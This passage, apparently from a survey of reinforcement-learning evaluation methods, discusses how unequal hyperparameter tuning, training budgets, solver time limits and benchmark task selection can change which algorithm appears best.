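CQL beats behaviour cloning by 653 points in the column for all settings, the only column an ordinary results table would include, but CQL was tried with 30 settings and behaviour cloning with three. With three settings each, behaviour cloning leads by 107 points. BREMEN and CRR were tried with equal numbers of settings, yet their order still depends on the budget, since CRR is ahead after three settings and behind after eight. When Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran their own searches of equal size on simulated energy management, share trading and industrial control, behaviour cloning was again competitive as long as few policies could be tested.

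### A declared search with separate test seeds

Equal budgets are easier to arrange when a program does the tuning. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) sets out a procedure for this. Researchers first divide the seeds, and any variations of the environment, into a tuning set and a test set. They then list the hyperparameters to search and the range of each, choose a search program, fix its budget and decide which score it should maximise. The program runs only on the tuning seeds. Finally, the researchers train with the best setting found on the test seeds and report those scores. They follow the same steps with the same budget for every baseline, and report all of these choices in their paper.

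The search should cover most of the hyperparameters because the important ones are hard to guess. Eimer and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time for three standard algorithms, with five seeds per value. The worst value came within a standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually mattered most, but which ones depended on the task. A grid search, which tries every combination of a few values, cannot cover that many hyperparameters, since seven with three values each require 2,187 runs.

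Eimer and colleagues compared automated search with a grid search on IDAAC, an algorithm for video games with randomly generated levels. IDAAC's developers had spent 810 runs on their grid search, while the automated searches had budgets of 16 or 64 runs. The best search program was DEHB, which gives many settings a short training run and continues only with the promising ones. Over three games, DEHB's settings had an average rank of 1.7 with 16 runs, compared with 2.0 for the developers' settings. With 64 runs, the average ranks were 1.0 and 1.3. Random search did worse than the developers' settings at both budgets. The small differences in rank mean little with three games and three searches per game, but matching an 810-run search with fewer than a tenth of the runs is useful for anyone with several baselines to tune.

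The experiments on seeds give a clearer result. In the cases below, the search programs tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm must swing itself upright. Lower scores are better.

| Search | Seeds per setting | Score on tuning seeds | Score on test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |

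DEHB looks slightly better than random search on the tuning seeds but is far worse on new seeds, probably because a more effective search is also better at finding settings that suit a particular seed. Averaging over three seeds during the search helped random search but not DEHB, and with ten seeds DEHB still scored 465 on the test seeds. These scores vary widely between searches, and DEHB did well in the larger experiments, so they are not a reason to avoid it. However, a paper that reports scores on tuning seeds for its own method and on new seeds for the baselines can produce a large gap through the choice of seeds alone. Here that choice makes a difference of 270 points, while the two search programs differ by seven on the tuning seeds.

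### One setting for many tasks

Researchers often tune each algorithm separately on every task, so chance can distort the comparison on each one. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this produces a wrong conclusion. They ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small control tasks, which gave them a reliable ranking for each task. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned each algorithm on each task.

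With three runs per setting, 54 percent of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly on CliffWorld and 47 percent did so on Acrobot. With 30 runs, more than most papers use, the figures were still 14 and 22 percent. The error rate fell to 1 percent or less on all six tasks only with 100 runs.

The proposed benchmark makes each algorithm use a single setting on all tasks. It has four steps:

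1. Run every setting a few times on every task. Three runs are enough.
2. Convert each score to a common scale, namely the share of all recorded runs on that task that scored lower.
3. Average over the tasks and select the setting with the highest average.
4. Run that setting many more times on each task and report the new scores.

Three runs per setting are enough because each setting is judged by its average over all tasks, which with six tasks means 18 runs. The overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated uses of the benchmark. Each use took about 1,762 hours of processor time, less than the 2,208 hours needed to tune separately for each task with ten runs per setting. However, three tuning runs give little information about individual tasks, and the rankings on those tasks still varied between simulations.

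Tuning an algorithm separately for each task can also hide how much it depends on tuning. A variant of DQN looked reliable on all six tasks when it had its own setting for each. With one setting for all of them, it did worse than random actions on CliffWorld and on the lunar landing task. Some studies tune on only a few tasks and use the result on the rest, as in the common advice to tune on five of 57 Atari games. Patterson and colleagues simulated this with two of their six tasks and found that the ranking varied widely depending on which two they used, even with 100 runs per setting.

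They also used the benchmark to settle a disagreement about whether DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control that explores by adding random noise to its actions, works better with noise that drifts smoothly over time or with independent noise at each step. After a search over 36 settings on 28 tasks, average performance did not differ meaningfully between the two, and the smooth noise was ahead on only ten tasks.

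Like the randomly drawn settings that Jordan and colleagues proposed, a single shared setting favors algorithms that need little tuning. It is a poor guide for an engineer with only one task and the resources to tune for it.

### JumpStart

Omi and colleagues studied tuning on a much larger scale. Their project, JumpStart, used nearly a million GPU-hours to train 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. The largest earlier offline study they list had 6,750 policies. Half of the datasets come from Atari games and half from continuous-control tasks, which include simulated walking robots, a robotic hand, a kitchen and several mazes. Five of the algorithms, including behaviour cloning, ran on all the datasets, and the other five ran only on the continuous-control ones.

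Omi and colleagues tried about 200 settings per dataset for most algorithms, combining random sampling with a program that favours regions where earlier settings did well. They scored each policy by its average over 100 episodes at the end of training. They also checked whether their search ranges were too narrow. If so, the best settings should cluster near the limits, but the top tenth were near a limit about as often as the rest.

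To avoid reporting the luckiest run, they averaged the top quarter of the settings for each algorithm and dataset in the main results. As a check, they took the setting at the 95th percentile, roughly the tenth best of 200, and retrained it with five seeds. The two procedures ranked the algorithms in nearly the same order.

In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A study that stops tuning when the scores level off can still get the order wrong. In Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising. One likely reason for the stable ranking is that the comparison had only five algorithms and one of them, BCQ, was far behind the others. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. That is enough to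 find a good policy, but separating closely ranked algorithms may take more.

They also found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92 percent of 731 pairs of an algorithm and a dataset, and in 83 percent after they removed outlying settings. These figures partly reflect the width of the search, which included learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. A narrower search would produce less variation between settings. Among the top quarter of settings, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings. Extra seeds are therefore a poor use of computation while the search is coarse, but they become as important as further settings once the search has found the good region.

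Tuning changed the ranking of well-known algorithms. IQL and BCQ both try to avoid actions that the recorded data do not support. BCQ restricts the policy to actions like those in the data, and IQL learns values only from actions that appear there. Omi and colleagues first ran each method's original code on 49 datasets with the recommended settings, or the closest available ones, and BCQ came out ahead. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both of their summary scores. The tuned versions came from a common software library, so some of the change could be due to the code. For CQL, at least, the original code did about as well as the tuned version. Behaviour cloning, often near the bottom of earlier rankings, moved to the middle in continuous control, and a version trained only on the better recordings came first in Atari.

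Researchers who cannot run a search for every baseline can still improve on the defaults. For each of six algorithms, Omi and colleagues found the best tenth of settings on some environments, took the median value of each hyperparameter, and tested those values on 25 held-out environments. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy that produced the recorded data gets 1. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with the library's defaults, 0.70 with the median values, and 0.93 with full tuning. Comparing a fully tuned new method with baselines at their library defaults could therefore create a gap of about 0.46 from tuning alone.

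### Hidden online tuning in offline reinforcement learning

Searching 200 settings with 100 episodes each takes 20,000 episodes for one algorithm on one dataset. In a simulator, this requires only computation. But people use offline reinforcement learning when trying out policies is expensive or dangerous, and someone who can run 20,000 episodes on the real system could also train on them.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that most offline papers rely on such trials without saying how many they used. They distinguish four settings that papers tend to mix up:

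| Setting | Trained offline | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One policy | No trials | No changes |
| Selection before deployment | Several policies | A limited number of trials to choose one | No changes |
| Selection after deployment | Several policies | No trials | Switching between policies according to their results |
| Offline-to-online | One policy | Limited interaction | Further training on new data |

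Many papers describe their work as if it were zero-shot, but they choose hyperparameters by running the resulting policies in the environment before deployment. The number of trials varies between papers and often goes unreported, so a higher score may only be the result of more trials. Some papers also choose different hyperparameter values or ranges for each dataset. Jackson and colleagues regard this as proposing a new method for every dataset, so they define a method to include one fixed range for each hyperparameter.

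Their protocol measures how good a policy a method delivers after a given number of trial episodes:

1. Draw settings at random from the method's ranges and train a policy at each one. Jackson and colleagues trained 20 per method and dataset.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and record each return.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a tuning session with them. At each turn a selection rule chooses a policy and receives one of its recorded returns.
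4. After each turn, note which policy looks best so far and record its true average return.
5. Repeat the simulated session 500 times and average the results.

The selection rule comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, which deals with a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. The rule must spend enough turns on each policy to judge it, but not waste turns on bad ones. A common version picks the policy with the highest value of

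$$\bar x_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the average return of policy $i$ so far, $n_i$ the number of times the rule has tried it, $t$ the total number of turns and $c$ a constant. The second term gives policies with few trials the benefit of the doubt.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had earlier plotted their curves against the number of policies tested, assuming that each test measures a policy's quality accurately. Jackson and colleagues counted single episodes instead, each of which gives only a noisy estimate of that quality. As a result, some of their curves dipped, meaning that a few more episodes led to a worse choice of policy.

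They traced the dips to what they call distractor policies. Some policies trained with the ReBRAC algorithm on one Hopper dataset had mediocre average returns but occasionally scored higher than the consistently better policies ever did. If a good policy always scores 90, and a distractor scores 100 in a quarter of its episodes and 50 in the rest, the distractor looks better 25 percent of the time after one episode each. With five such distractors, at least one looks better 76 percent of the time. The choice therefore gets worse while policies are still being tried for the first time, and improves once each has run for several episodes. Teams run the same risk when they choose between robot policies after only one or two trials of each.

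Across nine datasets, none of the ten algorithms was consistently best. ReBRAC ranked first at some budget on five datasets, and IQL did on four. The three model-based algorithms learn a simulator from the data and train the policy partly inside it. Except on the three datasets in which a simulated robot only has to move forward, they ranked sixth or lower at every budget and failed to beat behaviour cloning. Their developers had tested them only on simulated locomotion, and Jackson and colleagues took the hyperparameter ranges from the original papers, so the ranges may not suit other tasks. When Jackson and colleagues substituted ReBRAC for the part that trains the policy, the combination beat the other model-based algorithms on six of the nine datasets, so the weakness is not inherent in learning a simulator.

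The protocol's 500 simulated sessions all reuse the same 20 policies, so the published confidence intervals do not include how much the results would vary with another 20. The result also depends on the declared ranges. A developer who has already found good values on a benchmark can declare a narrow range around them, which makes the method appear to need hardly any tuning there. Requiring the same range across varied datasets makes this harder, but only if some of the datasets are new to the developer.

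Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, follow Jackson and colleagues in an additional analysis of BGP, their new method for planning routes through mazes, and report that it performs well with a modest search. Their main table, however, uses the older kind of comparison, with BGP's best result from a search over its key hyperparameters listed next to the baselines' official scores wherever these exist. In mazes that teleport a simulated four-legged robot at random, BGP succeeds in 90 to 93 percent of attempts and no baseline exceeds 53 percent. Tuning alone probably does not explain this gap. In the largest standard maze for the same robot, BGP leads by 88 to 78 on one dataset and ties at 88 on another, and the unequal searches make these results harder to interpret.

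### What "equal" should mean

Trying the same number of settings for each method favours methods with few hyperparameters. Suppose a third of each hyperparameter's range works well and all of them must be right at once. With two hyperparameters, one random setting in nine is good, and 20 tries include at least one good setting about 90 percent of the time. With five hyperparameters, only one in 243 is good, and 20 tries include one 8 percent of the time.

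Real methods are usually less extreme because most of their hyperparameters matter little on a given task. In JumpStart, VQ-BeT had twelve tuned hyperparameters, the most of any algorithm, but the top three typically accounted for about three quarters of the association between settings and scores. The important ones change from dataset to dataset, though, so the search still has to cover all twelve. VQ-BeT also had the fewest settings tried in continuous control, about 155 per dataset, while ACT, which came first overall, had 190 for its six hyperparameters. Trying more settings for VQ-BeT might have narrowed the gap.

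It is usually better to give complicated and simple methods the same total tuning budget, and to let each method's advocates decide which hyperparameters to search and which to fix in advance. Giving a complicated method a larger budget hides one of its disadvantages, because whoever uses it will have to do the extra tuning too. With equal budgets, a tuning curve shows whether the complicated method overtakes the simple one, and at what budget.

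Methods tuned over the same number of settings can also use very different amounts of computation. In the study of six control tasks by Patterson and colleagues, a run took 20 minutes for the neural-network algorithms and two minutes for the simpler ones, so the same processor time would cover ten times as many settings for the simpler algorithms. Computation is the natural unit of tuning effort when it is what limits the search, provided that all methods run on comparable hardware. It also works for search programs that stop bad runs early, where the number of settings is a poor measure of effort. When access to the real system limits the search, as with a physical robot or an occupied building, the unit should be the trial episode.

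Expert time is the hardest to equalise, and none of these studies measured it. Automated search reduces the differences, but people still choose the ranges. In their handbook, Patterson and colleagues recommend checking whether the best value lies at the edge of its range and, if so, widening the range and searching again. A team that does this for its own method but not for the baselines gives its method a better search, even if the final number of settings is the same.

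Expertise can also favour the baseline. A popular algorithm on a popular benchmark has settings that other groups have refined for years, so a new method tuned with 50 tries may have had much less tuning in total. Eimer and colleagues therefore ask researchers who reuse published settings to report where the settings came from and how they were chosen, and to tune again if they cannot find out.

Unequal tuning shows mostly in what a paper leaves out. The paper may list the final hyperparameters but not the ranges searched or the number of tries. A best value at the limit of its range suggests that the search stopped too soon, and in an offline study, different values for each dataset suggest unreported trials. If the paper does not report retraining with the chosen settings on new seeds, its scores are probably too high, especially for the method with the longest search.

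## Matching training data, computation and running time

Two methods with equally long hyperparameter searches can still differ in how much data and computation each training run uses, and in how long the trained policy takes to make a decision. Papers usually hold one of these quantities equal and let the others vary, and this choice can determine which method performs better.

### Five budgets

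Environment steps count the actions the agent takes during training. They are the natural budget when experience is hard to collect, as it is on a physical robot. In offline reinforcement learning, the equivalent budget is the size of the recorded dataset.

A gradient update is one adjustment of the network's weights, computed from a small batch of data. Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and draw their batches from it, so researchers can choose how many updates to make for each environment step. The number of updates is only a rough measure of computation, because each update takes more computation with a larger network or batch.

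Processor time covers everything the computer does, but it depends on the machine and on how well the code is written. Measuring energy use makes it possible to compare different hardware, such as an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU) that draws several times as much power. Training budgets don't include the time a trained policy takes to make each decision, which matters to whoever uses it.

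Suppose researchers compare two methods for training lift controllers. Method P updates its network once every four steps and runs 200,000 steps an hour. Method Q makes eight updates per step, takes 20 hours to run 100,000 steps, and produces a policy that simulates possible futures for 0.2 seconds before each decision. The scores are invented and show the percentage of passengers served within a minute.

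| Both methods get | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 environment steps | 62 | 80 |
| 800,000 gradient updates | 87 | 80 |
| 20 hours on the same machine | 88 | 80 |
| 100,000 environment steps, and 0.01 seconds per decision | 62 | 58 |

Q performs best only in the first row. P needs 3.2 million steps to make 800,000 updates, which is feasible in a simulator but would take far too long in a real building. In the last row, Q's policy has to cut its simulations short. Each row is a legitimate comparison, and a paper that reports only one should explain why its readers face that constraint.

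### Data-efficient Atari play

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) compared methods that used equal data but unequal computation. Each agent was allowed 100,000 interactions with a game, about two hours of play. The paper's model-based method, SimPLe, learns to predict the next screen image and reward. The main baseline was Rainbow, a model-free algorithm (one without a learned model) that combines DQN with several improvements. Rainbow needed at least twice as much data to reach SimPLe's score on more than half of the 26 games, and more than ten times as much on Freeway.

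SimPLe's policy also trained for 15.2 million steps inside the learned model. Rainbow's standard settings suit training runs of 50 million interactions. With those settings, it collects 20,000 interactions before it starts learning and then makes one update per four interactions, so a run of 100,000 interactions includes about 20,000 updates. Kaiser and colleagues tuned their Rainbow baseline, but for a budget of one million steps.

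van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to expect more from Rainbow. If a learned model reproduced every recorded transition perfectly, and the algorithm only queried it about situations that had really occurred, its output would be identical to the contents of the replay buffer. Replaying old experience more often should then work about as well as practising in an imperfect model. They made Rainbow update after every interaction, starting after 1,600 interactions, and lengthened the stretch of rewards used in each update from 3 steps to 20. This version replayed 3.2 million stored transitions. Its median score matched SimPLe's after 70,000 interactions and was about 25 percent higher after 100,000. It won 17 of the 26 games.

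Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, went further and made eight updates per interaction, 32 times the standard rate. The table gives scores after 100,000 interactions, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 100. The means are calculated from Kielak's scores for individual games.

| | Kaiser's Rainbow | SimPLe | Kielak's Rainbow |
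|---|---|---|---|
| Median over 26 games | 2.3 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| Mean over 26 games | 11 | 37 | 29 |
| Games won against SimPLe | 6 | – | 13 |

Kielak's Rainbow finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe's developers had reported more than three weeks for SimPLe. On Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its greatest advantage, the retuned Rainbow scored 25 and SimPLe 16.7. Kaiser and colleagues accepted the point in a later version of their paper. They compare SimPLe with each of the two retuned Rainbows and count 13 wins for each side in both comparisons, because SimPLe had improved since the preprint that van Hasselt and colleagues used.

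Kielak concludes that the gains in efficiency came from the extra updates, not the learned models. The experiments support only the narrower claim that extra updates are enough to match SimPLe's record of wins, though not its mean score. They do not isolate the contribution of SimPLe's model, which would require removing the model and keeping everything else the same. Both retuned versions of Rainbow also changed several settings at once, and Kielak chose eight updates per step because that number gave the best results.

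The same paper makes a second, cleaner comparison between DQN and Episodic Backward Update, a DQN variant that learns from whole episodes. The variant beat DQN on 20 of 25 games when DQN made one update every four steps, but on only 14 when DQN made one update every step.

Later results contradicted the conclusion that learned models bring no gain in efficiency. *EfficientZero*, the model-based method in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), reached a median of 116 and a mean of 190 on the same human scale with the same 100,000 interactions. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) matched it with BBF, a model-free descendant of Rainbow, in a quarter of the running time or less. BBF uses a much larger network and makes eight updates per step. Networks updated this often tend to overfit their earliest experience, so BBF periodically resets part of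 its weights.

Schwarzer and colleagues also plot score against GPU hours and compare BBF with its predecessor at several numbers of updates per step, evidence that was missing in 2019. BBF's lead stays near 45 points on the human scale, so extra updates cannot explain it. The two agents still differ in network size, which is part of what BBF proposes.

Comparisons on this benchmark still normally give each method the same number of interactions, but computation varies widely. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) converts the training times of several methods to a common GPU, and they range from 0.1 to 5 days. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports similar overall scores for three model-based methods that needed 17, 27 and 75 hours on the game Breakout. The method in *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels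 via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (2022) had a median score of 31, below the 41.5 of a method called SPR, but ran over 100 times faster. A researcher with little computation might therefore prefer the faster method despite its lower score.

Papers also measure data in different units. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so some papers call the same budget 100,000 steps and others call it 400,000. A reader who misses this may think one method had four times as much data as another.

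### Learned and classical solvers for routing problems

The Atari dispute was about computation during training, but in routing problems the time spent after training matters at least as much. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. The vehicle routing problem adds a depot and vehicles with limited capacity. Some learned solvers are policies that observe the map and the route so far, then choose the next stop. They are usually promoted for their speed, because one pass through a trained network replaces a long search.

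The classical baselines are search programs refined over decades. LKH-3 improves a tour by repeatedly exchanging a few of its links. HGS (hybrid genetic search) keeps a population of solutions for vehicle routing, combines them and improves the results. Both can stop early and return their best solution so far, so researchers can choose how long to run them. In many comparisons, researchers ran them for a long time and then praised the learned solver for being faster.

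*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared fast settings on both sides. The table shows three of its eleven travelling salesman instances. Each instance's name includes the number of cities, and the percentage is the gap to the best known tour.

| Instance | LKH-3 | SIL | DIFUSCO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pr1002 | 0.70%, 0.2 s | 0.82%, 27 s | 4.25%, 3 s | 17.02%, 6 s |
| rl5915 | 1.43%, 2 s | 5.41%, 39 s | 3.31%, 52 s | 9.42%, 169 s |
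| d18512 | 1.22%, 5 s | 5.56%, 41 s | 30.67%, 266 s | 29.64%, 4,767 s |

LKH-3 was both faster and more accurate than every learned solver on all eleven instances. LEHD slows down badly on larger instances because it reruns its network for each city it adds. SIL, which repeatedly rebuilds sections of a tour, scales better. It took 135 times as long as LKH-3 on the smallest instance but eight times as long on the largest.

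Even with up to an hour per instance, SIL still did worse than LKH-3, averaging 2.51 percent against 0.03 percent on 29 instances of this kind. On harder instances, with between 10,000 and 10 million cities, SIL averaged 21.34 percent and LKH-3 averaged 2.89 percent. Every solver got a single processor core, and the learned solvers also got a GPU.

In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result for learned solvers. They gave every solver the same 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds per instance. Solvers that would normally finish early used the remaining time to improve their routes with a simple search. On one set of vehicle routing instances, with half the customers in clusters, a learned solver called POMO produced routes 2.6 percent shorter than those of HGS after 0.7 seconds and 3.9 percent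 shorter after 5 seconds. Another learned solver, SGBS-EAS, produced routes 4.2 percent shorter than those of HGS after 50 seconds.

Several differences between the two studies favour the learned solvers in the second one. Its instances have only 100 customers. More importantly, its training and test instances come from the same map. Thyssens and colleagues generated 10,000 locations and drew each instance's customers from them at random. The learned solvers could therefore adapt to those locations during training, much as a delivery firm learns where its regular customers are. FrontierCO took solvers trained on uniformly random points and tested them on instances with quite different layouts.

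Testing on one region is fair if a firm serves only that region. In a complete comparison, the classical solvers would also use knowledge of the region, for example by having their settings tuned on the training instances. Training on the test map did not always help, however. On a clustered version of the travelling salesman problem, the solver NeuOpt had a gap of 2.36 percent after training on the test map and 0.32 percent after training on freshly generated maps of the same type.

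The favourable result is also an exception within the study. HGS was best at every time limit on the other six sets of vehicle routing instances. On the travelling salesman problem, the best result for any learned solver was a 0.01 percent lead over LKH-3 on one of seven sets.

The 4 percent lead is open to some doubt. LKH-3, which also solves vehicle routing problems, finished within 0.22 percent of HGS on that set after 50 seconds. If the lead is real, the learned solver found savings that two very different search programs both missed. HGS usually leaves little room for improvement at this size. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, ran it for ten seconds on uniformly random instances with 100 customers, and its routes averaged 0.014 percent longer than the best from three separate runs. Clustered instances may be harder, but a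 difference in how the programs round distances or limit the number of vehicles could also create a gap of several percent. It would therefore be worth recomputing all the routes' lengths with one independent program.

### Spreading the cost of training over later use

Equal time limits leave out the training of the learned solver, which can take days. Whether this matters depends on how often someone will use the result. Afifi calculates the number of instances after which a learned solver has repaid its training energy:

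$$N = \frac{D}{e_h - e_a}$$

Here $D$ is the energy used for training, $e_h$ is the energy the heuristic (the classical search program) uses per instance, and $e_a$ is the energy the learned solver uses per instance. Suppose a hypothetical solver needs 36 million joules (10 kilowatt-hours) for training. If it uses 20 joules per instance and the heuristic uses 200, it saves 180 joules per instance, and the total savings equal the training energy after 200,000 instances. A firm that solves 1,000 instances a day would reach that point in about seven months.

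The result depends heavily on how long the heuristic runs. If a shorter run uses 30 joules and still gives good enough routes, the learned solver saves only 10 joules per instance and breaks even after 3.6 million instances, or almost ten years. If a run of 15 joules is good enough, the learned solver uses more energy on every instance and never recovers the energy used to train it.

Something close to this happened in Afifi's measurements. A network for problems with 50 customers took 4.62 million joules to train and used 6.60 joules per instance on a desktop workstation. HGS with a limit of ten seconds used 40.69 joules, which puts break-even at about 135,500 instances. Afifi then looked for the cheapest HGS setting that met the same quality requirement, a gap below 5 percent both on average and for all but the worst twentieth of instances. Ten iterations were enough:

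| 50 customers | Average gap | Energy per instance | Time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGS, 10 seconds | about 0% | 40.69 J | 626 ms |
| Learned solver | 1.78% | 6.60 J | 30 ms |
| HGS, 10 iterations | 1.96% | 0.184 J | 2.4 ms |

The times are averages for a machine that works on many instances at once, so a ten-second search appears as 626 milliseconds. The short HGS run gives routes of nearly the same quality as the network's for about a thirty-sixth of the energy. No network that met the requirement used less energy than the short run, on this workstation or on a larger server, or with 100 customers instead of 50. Afifi chose the short setting on separate development instances, so the result does not come from picking a setting that happened to do well on the test set.

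A looser tolerance can restore the energy saving. At 10 percent, a network that builds each route in a single pass became acceptable for problems with 100 customers. It used 0.119 joules per instance, against 0.407 for the adequate HGS run that used the least energy, but it would have to solve about 103 million instances to save as much energy as its training used.

Using the formula requires deciding what to count in each term. Afifi's figure for training energy covers one training run and excludes the hyperparameter search. If the search for the invented solver above had taken 50 runs that each used the same energy, the solver would break even after 10 million instances instead of 200,000. Retraining also adds to the energy used. Even with only one run each time, a firm whose customers change so quickly that it retrains every 150,000 instances would use 240 joules of training energy per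 instance to save 180. The dispute over learned chip placement is also partly about what to count as a method's computation.

The heuristic's measured energy use depends on which hardware the meter covers. On the server, Afifi's meter covered a module that combines a processor with a GPU, so the figure for HGS included the energy drawn by an idle GPU. By this measure, its ten-second runs used 169 joules per instance, and the break-even point for 50 customers dropped to about 23,200 instances. This accounting may suit a firm that already owns such a server, but not one that would run HGS on an ordinary processor.

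Solutions that meet the same quality requirement can still differ in quality. Replacing the ten-second HGS run with the network saves 34 joules of computing energy but makes the routes 1.78 percent longer. On a 100-kilometre tour, a van that burns 10 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres would use an extra 0.18 litres, which contain more than six million joules. For real deliveries, the HGS run therefore uses less energy overall. The network's saving matters only when nobody drives the routes, for instance when a planner estimates costs for thousands of possible depot locations.

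### How unequal budgets show in a paper

Readers can see most of these problems in the axes and column headings. A learning curve plotted against environment steps doesn't show differences in computation, and one plotted against hours doesn't show differences in data. Plotting the same scores both ways requires no further training. For replay-based methods, including baselines, the number of updates per step should appear next to the number of steps.

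A comparison between a learned policy and a search program may be misleading if it reports the program's score at only one running time. Scores at several time limits, including very short ones, show whether the program would have matched the policy sooner. It also matters whether the reported time is for one instance or an average over a large batch. A GPU may solve hundreds of small problems together with a low average time per problem, but a dispatcher with one urgent delivery has to wait for the whole computation.

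## Choosing the tasks and the conditions of evaluation

Even when two methods get equal tuning and equal budgets, their ranking can reverse on other tasks, or on the same tasks under slightly different rules. A benchmark suite is a sample of tasks, so a ranking on it supports a general claim only to the extent that the sample represents the tasks the claim covers. For example, tests in ten office buildings are weak evidence of how lift controllers would perform in a hospital.

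A small sample of tasks is unreliable even if it is representative. Suppose two methods are equally likely to do better on any new task. On ten randomly chosen tasks, the newer method would win on seven or more 17 percent of the time, even with enough seeds to know every average exactly. More seeds reduce the uncertainty about these ten tasks but add no information about others. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found that, on several common machine-learning benchmarks, choosing different tasks could considerably change the relative performance of algorithms.

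### How often a smaller suite changes the winner

Omi and colleagues measured this effect on the 57 continuous-control datasets in JumpStart. On the full set, ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, came first on both the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from the policy that produced the data). They then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often another algorithm came first on both measures. This happened in 24.7 percent of subsets with 10 datasets, 23.8 percent with 12, 20.8 percent with 15 and 15.45 percent with 20. With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10 percent.

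Published evaluations are often this small. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return, used 12 continuous-control datasets. Omi and colleagues searched their random subsets and found one with 10 datasets on which Decision Transformer clearly wins, and two with 12 datasets each, one clearly won by ACT and the other by BCQ. A short search can be enough to find a different winner. Someone who drew three random subsets of 10 datasets each would have a 57 percent chance of getting at least one in which ACT lost on both measures.

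Many of these changes are probably swaps between algorithms that perform about equally well, because the strongest algorithms had similar overall scores. But each subset is part of the full suite, so the two rankings agree more than rankings on separate sets of tasks would. The 57 datasets are also a sample, and several of them contain data from the same simulated robot.

Researchers who lack the compute to run a full suite can choose a subset of tasks that preserves the ranking better than a random one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of shortening benchmarks for language-model agents, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation with the full ranking fell as low as 0.54 for random subsets, but never below 0.87 for tasks of medium difficulty. Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails don't help rank them. However,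 selecting tasks by difficulty requires earlier results, and it only preserves the ranking on the original benchmark.

### Kendall's tau and the source of the data

Omi and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order. For $n$ algorithms without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

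Suppose one suite ranks four algorithms A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (A and B, C and D), so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. Tau treats all positions alike, so swapping only A and B gives 0.67, the same as swapping only C and D, although only the first swap changes the winner.

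The 57 datasets come from five kinds of source, and the leading algorithm varies between them:

| Who or what produced the data | Datasets | Leading algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | ACT |
| A planner together with a trained policy | 6 | ACT |
| Scripted controllers | 8 | BCQ |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Policies trained by behaviour cloning, at least in part | 4 | Decision Transformer |

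Kendall's tau between the algorithm rankings from two data sources averaged 0.164 for the optimality gap and 0.173 for the interquartile mean. On average, two rankings agreed on the order of about 58 or 59 percent of algorithm pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Earlier work had found that rankings on machine-generated data may not carry over to human demonstrations. In this comparison, rankings also disagreed across different kinds of machine-generated data.

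Much of this disagreement comes from the small size of the groups. Random groups of the same sizes had an average tau of only about 0.26, which means that 63 percent of pairs were in the same order, so the source of the data accounts for only the difference between 63 percent and 58 or 59 percent. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, which also varied by source. Still, a laboratory that trains robots on human demonstrations should be wary of a ranking based mostly on data from trained policies.

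### One robot in two suites

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, appears in two popular suites, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both versions use the MuJoCo physics simulator and reward the robot for hopping forward. The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, and its reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In Gym, an episode ends when the robot falls, but in the DeepMind version the robot stays on the ground, receiving no reward, until 1,000 steps have passed.

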